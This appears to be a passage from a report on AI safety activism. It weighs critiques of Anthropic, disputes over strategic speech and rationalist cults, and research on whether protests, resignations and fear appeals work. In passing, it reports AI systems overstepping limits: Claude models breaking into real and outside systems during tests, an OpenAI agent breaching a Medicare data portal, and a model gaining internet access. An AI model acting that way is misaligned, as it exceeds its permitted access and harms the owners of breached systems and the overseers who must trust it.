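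Alexander replies to a cruder version of the critique, that the companies invented the danger. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at big AI conferences, mostly academics without company ties. Over half put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The survey is good evidence that the fear does not depend on owning Anthropic shares, but it does not show whether owning them makes people prefer gentler remedies.

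Some AI safety researchers have criticised Anthropic despite these ties. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Most of these critics could speak freely because they worked elsewhere.

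### The quarrel over strategic speech

In 2026 Rob Bensinger of MIRI and Scott Alexander argued on X about whether effective altruists say what they think. Bensinger accused them of being "extremely strategic" in how they present their views, and of appealing to modesty whenever they wanted to dismiss an unwelcome view. He wrote that Dario Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy assume, until someone proves otherwise, that alignment can be solved and that governments cannot cooperate. He also accused them of playing down their fears to gain influence they can use later.

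He thought ordinary scientists would have done better, because they are bad at political games and would have blurted out their concerns. In his view, society relies on experts being this open, because when they have complicated private agendas, nobody else can tell what they believe.

Alexander called the accusation untrue. Karnofsky had publicly put his p(doom) at 50% and said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause. Amodei had put his at 25% and said he wished there were five or ten more years. Alexander argued that they don't believe everything except a pause is hopeless, so they don't say it. He added that MIRI itself would have benefited from more strategy. MIRI introduced DeepMind's founders to investors and helped to excite Silicon Valley about superintelligence, but the investors seem to have absorbed the message that AI would be powerful more than the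 warning that it would be fatal.

Another participant, who knew the Open Philanthropy researchers well, thought both men were confused. This participant said Bensinger's description partly fit Anthropic's leaders but not the Open Philanthropy group, who had spent years writing about AI takeover. The participant also said Amodei was optimistic in public because he sincerely believed catastrophic misalignment was unlikely.

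The public statements support what Alexander says about the people he names, but Bensinger has better evidence about organisations. CeSIA hid a belief for strategic reasons when it removed its page on risks, and ControlAI was advised to do the same by avoiding the subject.

Alexander's larger complaint was about cooperation. He thinks the field should try several desperate strategies at once and would like to support the campaign for a pause, but he fears that campaigners will use any help they get to attack other safety advocates. His later essay against SURA develops the same worry.

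### Whether campaigning spoils a culture

In a 2023 comment on the debate over a pause, Ngo described two futures for the AI safety community. In one, its members stay curious and nerd out about how AI works, much as early hackers did about computers. In the other, they come to resemble the environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and carbon capture, and end up hostile to the most productive research because it might make people feel better without solving the "real problem". He wrote that public advocacy could be valuable, but that a campaign to pause AI risked pushing people towards the second future.

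Ngo's evidence was mostly about the mood among members. Some had begun to hesitate before paying for ChatGPT. Ngo accepted that their money made no difference to OpenAI and thought their concern was what the purchase would signal. He argued that groups trying to do good often pick a virtue loosely connected with good results and display it until the connection disappears. He thought this had already happened with pessimism.

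Readers mostly disagreed. One reversed the comparison, saying that researchers make slow progress and draw more talent into building AI, while campaigners form coalitions and move hundreds of billions of dollars, as environmentalists did for clean energy. Another said that finding a future depressing is not evidence that it is the wrong one, and that organising can be fun too. A third pointed out that people can adopt whichever activist beliefs are true and leave the rest. On the boycott, one reader said that climate activists who quietly give up flying and driving are harder to dismiss in public, which fits Attari's finding that personal conduct affects credibility.

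Ngo had a fair point about incentives inside a movement, since a campaigner who discovers that alignment is easier than expected may have colleagues who don't want to hear it. But a researcher at an AI company who discovers that alignment is harder than expected faces the same problem and also has a salary at stake. Mixing the two groups probably protects their reasoning better than keeping campaigners out. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives a political reason to mix more widely, arguing that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

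### When small groups went wrong

A few small groups on the edge of the rationalist community became abusive or violent. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the community, interviewed people who had been in or near such groups and counted perhaps half a dozen in a 2025 article for Asterisk magazine, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* They included a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus and parts of Leverage Research, an organisation whose members probed one another's minds so intensively that some came to fear demonic influence.

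According to Brennan, newcomers hope to learn to think far better than others and join a small elite that shapes the future, as Yudkowsky's early essays seem to promise. Most readers find that the essays make them a little more careful but don't solve their problems. Disappointed readers are easily exploited by anyone who claims to have the real technique.

High stakes make extreme demands sound reasonable. If the group's work might decide whether humanity survives, a member who wants a weekend off seems to be betraying billions of people. Brennan found that groups were especially likely to go wrong when members spent their days analysing each other's psychology, because they could not check their conclusions against outside results. A member told that their doubts come from a hidden mental flaw cannot test that claim the way a programmer tests code, by running it and seeing whether it crashes.

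Isolation removes the remaining checks. When someone lives, works and socializes with the same few people, leaving means losing home, job and friends at once, and nobody nearby will say that the leader's theory is odd. The burned-out newcomer at the 2026 residency, who could not get away from talk of AI, had a mild version of this problem.

The worst case is the group that outsiders call the Zizians, after the blogger Ziz LaSota. LaSota had spent time in Bay Area rationalist circles. LaSota's beliefs combined fear of AI with strict veganism, a theory that the two halves of a brain can be separate people, and an extreme reading of decision theory under which one should never yield to a threat. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others after they blocked the entrance to a rationalist gathering. Several followers later lived in trucks on a landlord's property in Vallejo, California.

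Authorities have linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025: those of the landlord, the parents of one associate, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont, and two associates killed in confrontations. Prosecutors have charged several people with murder or other serious crimes.

None of the victims was building AI, so these were not attempts to prevent extinction. Fear of AI seems to have contributed indirectly, by helping convince members that they were among the very few people who understood what was at stake. The disputes that turned deadly were over things like rent and family, and the refusal to back down from any threat may have contributed more to them than any view about superintelligence.

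High stakes cannot be the whole explanation, because many thousands of people have read the same essays and share the same fears without joining such a group. Isolation separates the failed groups from the rest more clearly, though Brennan chose groups that had failed and did not compare them with isolated households that turned out fine. The theory suggests keeping some friends who don't care about AI, income that doesn't depend on the group, and work that can visibly fail. People who follow this advice lose little even if the theory is wrong.

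## Whether resignations, campaigns and protests change anything

Activists seldom get quick, clear feedback on whether their work is effective. A campaigner whose march changes no votes can still believe that it influenced people's thinking, and a researcher can believe the same about a paper that nobody uses. The choice between quiet work and escalation depends largely on what each achieves, and most of the good evidence on that comes from other movements.

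### Radical groups and their moderate neighbours

People who defend disruptive protest often say that it makes milder campaigners look reasonable. A movement's radicals could increase or reduce support for its moderates, and sociologists call either change a radical flank effect.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, looked for the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics. Its members might hold peaceful marches, or they might damage property and, in the climate version, throw stones at the cars of oil company employees. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group and rated it:

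| Average rating of the peaceful group | Animal rights, other group peaceful | Animal rights, other group radical | Climate, other group peaceful | Climate, other group radical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Identification with the group | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Willingness to act for it | not measured | not measured | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The two experiments used different scales, but in both, support for the moderates rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If you picked at random one person who had read about radicals and one who had not, the first would be the stronger supporter of the moderates about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if radicals made no difference. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates'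 gain.

Radical aims without radical tactics did not raise support for the moderates in either experiment. These results therefore give little reason to demand a permanent ban on AI mainly to make a lighter law look modest.

Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which probably sharpened the contrast between them. Simpson and colleagues also expect the benefit to shrink, or even reverse, if opponents convince the public that radicals and moderates are the same people. This could happen to AI campaigners, since few newspaper readers could say how PauseAI and Stop AI differ. After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, some Silicon Valley figures blamed AI critics in general, and the suspect had joined online forums run by both groups.

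In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues got more mixed results from two experiments with fake newspaper articles. A radical flank raised support for the moderates among 485 people who read about a British campaign over university catering, but it only lowered support for the radicals among 455 people who read about an American campaign against fracking.

### What extreme tactics cost

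Radical protest can also reduce a movement's support among people who hear only about its radicals. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on this, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a psychology site. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property, whether the cause was animal rights, opposition to abortion or opposition to Donald Trump. Participants saw the acts as immoral, felt less connected to the activists and so identified with them less. In five of the six experiments, support for the cause itself also fell.

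Activists may misjudge how extreme tactics affect public support. In *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an earlier version of the research, self-described activists said they would use extreme tactics because they believed such tactics win people over.

James Ozden, who founded the protest research group Social Change Lab, objects that the experiments leave out publicity. He says that every participant in *Feinberg et al., 2020* reads about a protest, whereas outside the laboratory a blockade usually gets much more coverage than a rally. Suppose a rally reaches 10,000 people and wins over 2% of them, while a blockade reaches a million and wins over 0.5%. The rally gains 200 supporters and the blockade 5,000. But if the blockade instead puts off 0.5% of its audience, it loses 5,000 supporters, and more coverage makes the loss bigger. Ozden's objection therefore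 holds only if a disruptive protest wins more support than no protest at all, and an experiment that compares disruptive protests with mild ones cannot test that.

More recent results suggest that radical protests mainly turn people against the protesters themselves. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian students and one with 511 people in Britain. Descriptions of blockades and spray paint alienated readers from the protesters, but Nylund found no evidence that they reduced support for the wider climate movement or for climate action.

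### Frightening people

Most AI risk campaigns, disruptive or not, try to alarm people into acting. Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in public health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 participants. It found that these messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, and it found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. They worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than a repeated one, such as exercising.

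Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked only at intentions and behaviour, in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, and examined what else the messages said:

| Type of frightening message | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All messages | 0.31 |
| Says that the recommended action works | 0.35 |
| Does not mention whether it works | 0.18 |
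| About cancer | 0.55 |
| About the environment or society | 0.06 |

Telling people that an action would protect them made the message stronger, but telling them they were capable of doing it made no clear difference. Voters who hear that AI may kill everyone have no remedy as obvious as quitting is for a smoker warned about lung cancer, so campaigners should probably explain how a treaty or a law would reduce the danger. By this evidence, Yudkowsky's 2022 post "Death with Dignity", which told readers that humanity would almost certainly fail, is a poor model for recruiting the public.

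The effect for environmental and social topics, 0.06, is the most relevant to AI and the most discouraging, but it comes from only 11 comparisons. Four-fifths of all the messages were about health.

Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. Of the 54 articles reviewed in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, only one measured behaviour. That article found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine.

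The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect of warnings about AI by showing news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments, published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risk without reducing concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence, at least for ordinary readers, against Gary Marcus's complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from existing harms. But participants remained more worried about the present harms, and a headline experiment cannot show whether anyone would later join a march or change their vote.

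### A week on a London motorway

In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for most of a working week. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2024, after Social Change Lab had released the main results.

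The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have become more favourable towards Friends of the Earth, which is consistent with a positive radical flank effect.

A United Nations climate summit opened during the same fortnight, so the blockade may not explain all of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil went with 0.09 extra points of support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for a rise in support of about 0.02 points, but average support rose by 0.06. Even if the link between awareness and support is entirely causal, Just Stop Oil accounts for only about a third of the increase, or less than one of the 2.6 percentage points.

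Support for climate policies also rose, but not by more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. If anything, their increase was slightly smaller, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. There were also signs of polarisation, with people who already disliked climate groups becoming less supportive of climate policies as they heard more about the protests. A blockade can apparently help a moderate organisation without increasing support for the policies it wants.

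### Rain on the day of a protest

Protests tend to be biggest where people already agree with them, so a researcher can't measure their effect simply by comparing towns that had large protests with towns that didn't. Rain helps researchers get around this problem because it keeps people at home regardless of their politics.

On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the country. Turnout was about 60% lower where it rained, according to Quartz's *Political protests are effective but not for the reason you think*. By comparing rainy and dry districts, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues found in *Do Political Protests Matter?* that each additional protester brought in well over one extra Republican vote in the 2010 midterm elections. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively if their districts had seen large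 rallies.

The method assumes that rain affects votes only by shrinking protests. If 1,000 of the 3,000 votes in the example had some other connection with the weather, the estimate would fall from five votes per protester to 3.3. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, Mellon (2025) reviewed 289 studies, listed 194 possible connections of this kind, and calculated that plausible ones are often large enough to overturn published results.

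Klein Teeselink and Melios, in *Weather to Protest*, used rainfall to study the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. Their method allows for links between nearby counties, and they found that the usual method overstates the protests' effect. Dolan (2026), in *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash*, reports their published estimate that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points in counties that had a protest. Turnout did not change, so the protests seem to have changed people's minds. But in surveys taken immediately after the protests, fewer people called themselves Democrats, so measuring the effect in June would have suggested that the protests backfired.

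These two movements may be exceptions. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) examined 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, including climate strikes and marches for gun control. Tweets and internet searches about each issue jumped when the protests began, then fell to normal within two weeks. Apart from Black Lives Matter, the protests had almost no measurable effect on opinions or voting. The Women's March of January 2017 drew more than four million people, so a large turnout was not enough by itself to change either.

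Part of the analysis compares counties that had more protests with counties that had fewer, which misses any effect that spreads through national news. A revised version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, adds that protests generally provoke no political backlash unless they turn violent. Gethin and Pons also suggest that rule-breaking protests achieve more than orderly ones, because Black Lives Matter moved legislators as well as voters. Their evidence for this is a single wave of protests, which followed a killing that millions of people had watched on video.

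AI protests have been tiny by comparison. The October 2026 walkout brought only about two dozen people to OpenAI's headquarters. Judging by past American protests, its organisers should expect a short burst of attention and no measurable change in votes.

### The 3.5% figure

Campaigners often cite a more hopeful finding from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who worked with Maria Stephan to build a database of resistance campaigns since 1900. Chenoweth observed in 2013 that no government in the database had survived a challenge in which at least 3.5% of the population took part at the peak. Extinction Rebellion adopted 3.5% as a target, which would mean about 12 million people in the United States.

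Chenoweth has since warned against using the 3.5% figure as a target. Two campaigns passed the threshold and still failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011, while many others succeeded with far fewer people. The figure is also weak evidence that turnout causes success, because a movement that can bring out 3.5% of a country probably has much of the country on its side already. The campaigns in the database sought to overthrow a government or win independence, and nobody knows whether the same threshold applies to regulating an industry, let alone to a treaty that several governments must sign. Gethin and Pons also cite Chenoweth's more recent finding that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen to its lowest level in more than a century.

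The nuclear freeze movement, the model for the October walkout, is a closer comparison. Its 1982 rally in New York drew a million people, about 0.4% of Americans. The following year the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution calling for a freeze, but no freeze followed. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles. Historians still argue over how much credit belongs to the protesters and how much to Mikhail Gorbachev.

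### What Americans think about AI

Most Americans already agree with campaigners that AI is developing too fast. In a poll that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults said so, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one. It also cited a September poll by Quinnipiac University, in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

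That 73% measures concern, while YouGov's finding in October 2025 that 53% thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity measures perceived likelihood. A person can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that the past year's campaigns changed opinion.

Even identical questions would reveal little about a single event. When opinion is evenly split, the margin of error on the difference between two polls of *n* people each is

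1.96 × √(0.5/*n*).

With 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error on the change between two polls is 4.4 percentage points. Detecting a shift of 1.5 points, about the size of the Black Lives Matter effect, would take roughly 17,000 people in each poll. An ordinary monthly poll would therefore probably miss an effect of that size from a resignation or protest.

### What followed Coxon's resignation

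Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got attention. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that five days later, the posts about it had 28 times as many views as those about Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. MPR News ran an Associated Press story, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), the next day, so the warning also reached people who don't follow the industry.

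Leike led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence and left in May 2024, publicly complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products. He was more senior than Coxon and made a similar accusation, so timing probably explains much of why Coxon's resignation reached more people. By September 2026 AI was far more capable, and Evan Hubinger's reply gave journalists a second insider to quote. Coxon may also have been more persuasive because he gave up his Anthropic shares to leave, as Mills (2026) reported for Axios. An employee who resigns next year cannot count on an audience like Coxon's.

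It is much harder to trace what the attention did:

| What followed the resignation | When | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and Dario Amodei said publicly that they largely agreed with Coxon | Within five days | None, since both were answering Coxon |
| Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence | September | Sanders was already a critic of the industry, and bills take time to draft |
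| OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days | From 20 September | One of the models had gained limited internet access |
| Activists rallied in 50 cities and campuses | 20 October | The organisers had launched their campaign in August |
| Anthropic delayed a large training run and moved researchers to safety work | Autumn | Its models had broken into outside systems during tests |
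| More than 1,000 people signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe | November | Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and its shares were about to start trading |

Only Hubinger's and Amodei's responses clearly happened because of Coxon. They matter because campaigners can now quote a chief executive and a senior alignment researcher against anyone who calls the fear absurd. But as paddo points out, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree" and then published a plan to keep building.

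The behaviour of AI systems also gave people reason for caution. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. It had disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September, the last a day after Coxon resigned. Also in September, the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. Someone who became more worried that autumn could have been reacting to Coxon, to the break-ins or to the models' growing abilities, and most pollsters don't ask which.

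The resignation may still have helped other efforts succeed. The organisers of the October walkout quoted Coxon on their page, and the rally might have been smaller without the quote. Such contributions are real but very hard to measure. By early December, Congress had not passed Sanders' bill.

### What the 2025 hunger strikes obtained

The hunger strikers outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind won no concessions at the time, but one of them, Michaël Trazzi, later heard something close to what he had asked for. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say that Google DeepMind would halt frontier development if the other major companies did the same. In January 2026, four months after the strike, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. Hassabis had long favoured international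 cooperation on AI and might well have given the same answer without the strike. His answer also did not commit Google DeepMind to anything.

The more specific a protest's demand is, the easier it is to tell whether the protest won it. Elliot Callender is now demanding that Anthropic put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on its products. If it does, few people will believe that it chose that wording independently of the strike, but if it only announces more safety research, Callender will have no way to know whether the strike contributed.

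### Research and policy work by the same standard

Quiet work has a mixed record too. Its clearest successes are decisions that a company has attributed to a safety test. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. No resignation or protest on record has such a direct link to a decision about a particular model. But shelving the model had only a modest effect, since OpenAI released a successor in November.

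Influential technical research can also do harm. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system on human judgements of its behaviour, partly as a step towards alignment. OpenAI later used the technique to make ChatGPT helpful and polite. The technique made language models easier to control but also much easier to sell. Any assessment of its influence has to include the race between AI companies that followed ChatGPT, and people in the field still disagree about whether it has made the world safer.

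Policy specialists can point to laws as evidence of their influence. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed a lighter bill, SB 53, a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its drafters and negotiators clearly influenced its wording. The bill may have passed partly because of the publicity around SB 1047 and public unease about AI, so campaigners can claim some credit too. Nobody has measured whether publishing a safety framework makes a catastrophe less likely.

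ControlAI's briefings for British lawmakers come closest to a direct test of persuasion, because the group asked each person for a signature and could count the results. It gave more than 150 briefings and gained 112 supporters, which is a good result for a small organisation. But the evidence doesn't show what the signatures led to, and most protest research is similarly limited to measuring opinions.

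Quiet work therefore has a somewhat better record of influencing particular decisions, while resignations and protests are better at getting attention. Neither has yet produced a lasting slowdown in AI development. Someone who rejects protest because its effects are unproven should be equally doubtful that most research papers have an effect.

### From climate protests to AI

The studies of other movements mostly cover short periods. Simpson's participants gave their ratings minutes after reading, and Social Change Lab finished its survey within about two weeks of the blockade. But the Tea Party's effect on Congress took more than a year to appear. Gethin and Pons cite research suggesting that the first Earth Day, in 1970, raised long-run support for the environment only among people who were of school age at the time. An effect that takes a generation would come too late for people who expect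 the decisive events in 2027.

Most of the studies also measure public opinion, which AI campaigners already have on their side. If 64% of Americans already think AI is moving too fast, persuading another 1% matters less than getting the 64% to care about it when they vote. Protests draw extra attention to an issue, but that attention fades within about two weeks, so a protest in the week of a vote in Congress is likely to achieve more than a bigger one at a random time.

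Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, so people could easily tell the two apart. Social Change Lab thinks the benefit to moderates may be strongest in large movements, where the public can clearly tell moderates from radicals. By contrast, few people could name a moderate AI safety group, and if the first group they hear about is blocking a door, they may judge the whole cause by it.

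AI protesters do have an unusual audience, because some of the people who walk past a hunger striker outside Anthropic think their employer may end the world, which oil workers seldom believe of theirs. Coxon's former colleagues called the resignation posts "broadly accurate". If a protest persuades ten key engineers to object to a training run, it could matter more than a small shift in national opinion, and none of these studies would detect it. Campaigners know the dates of their own protests, so they could look for such effects by copying Social Change Lab's method and surveying the same employees and voters before and after a protest, and again six months later.
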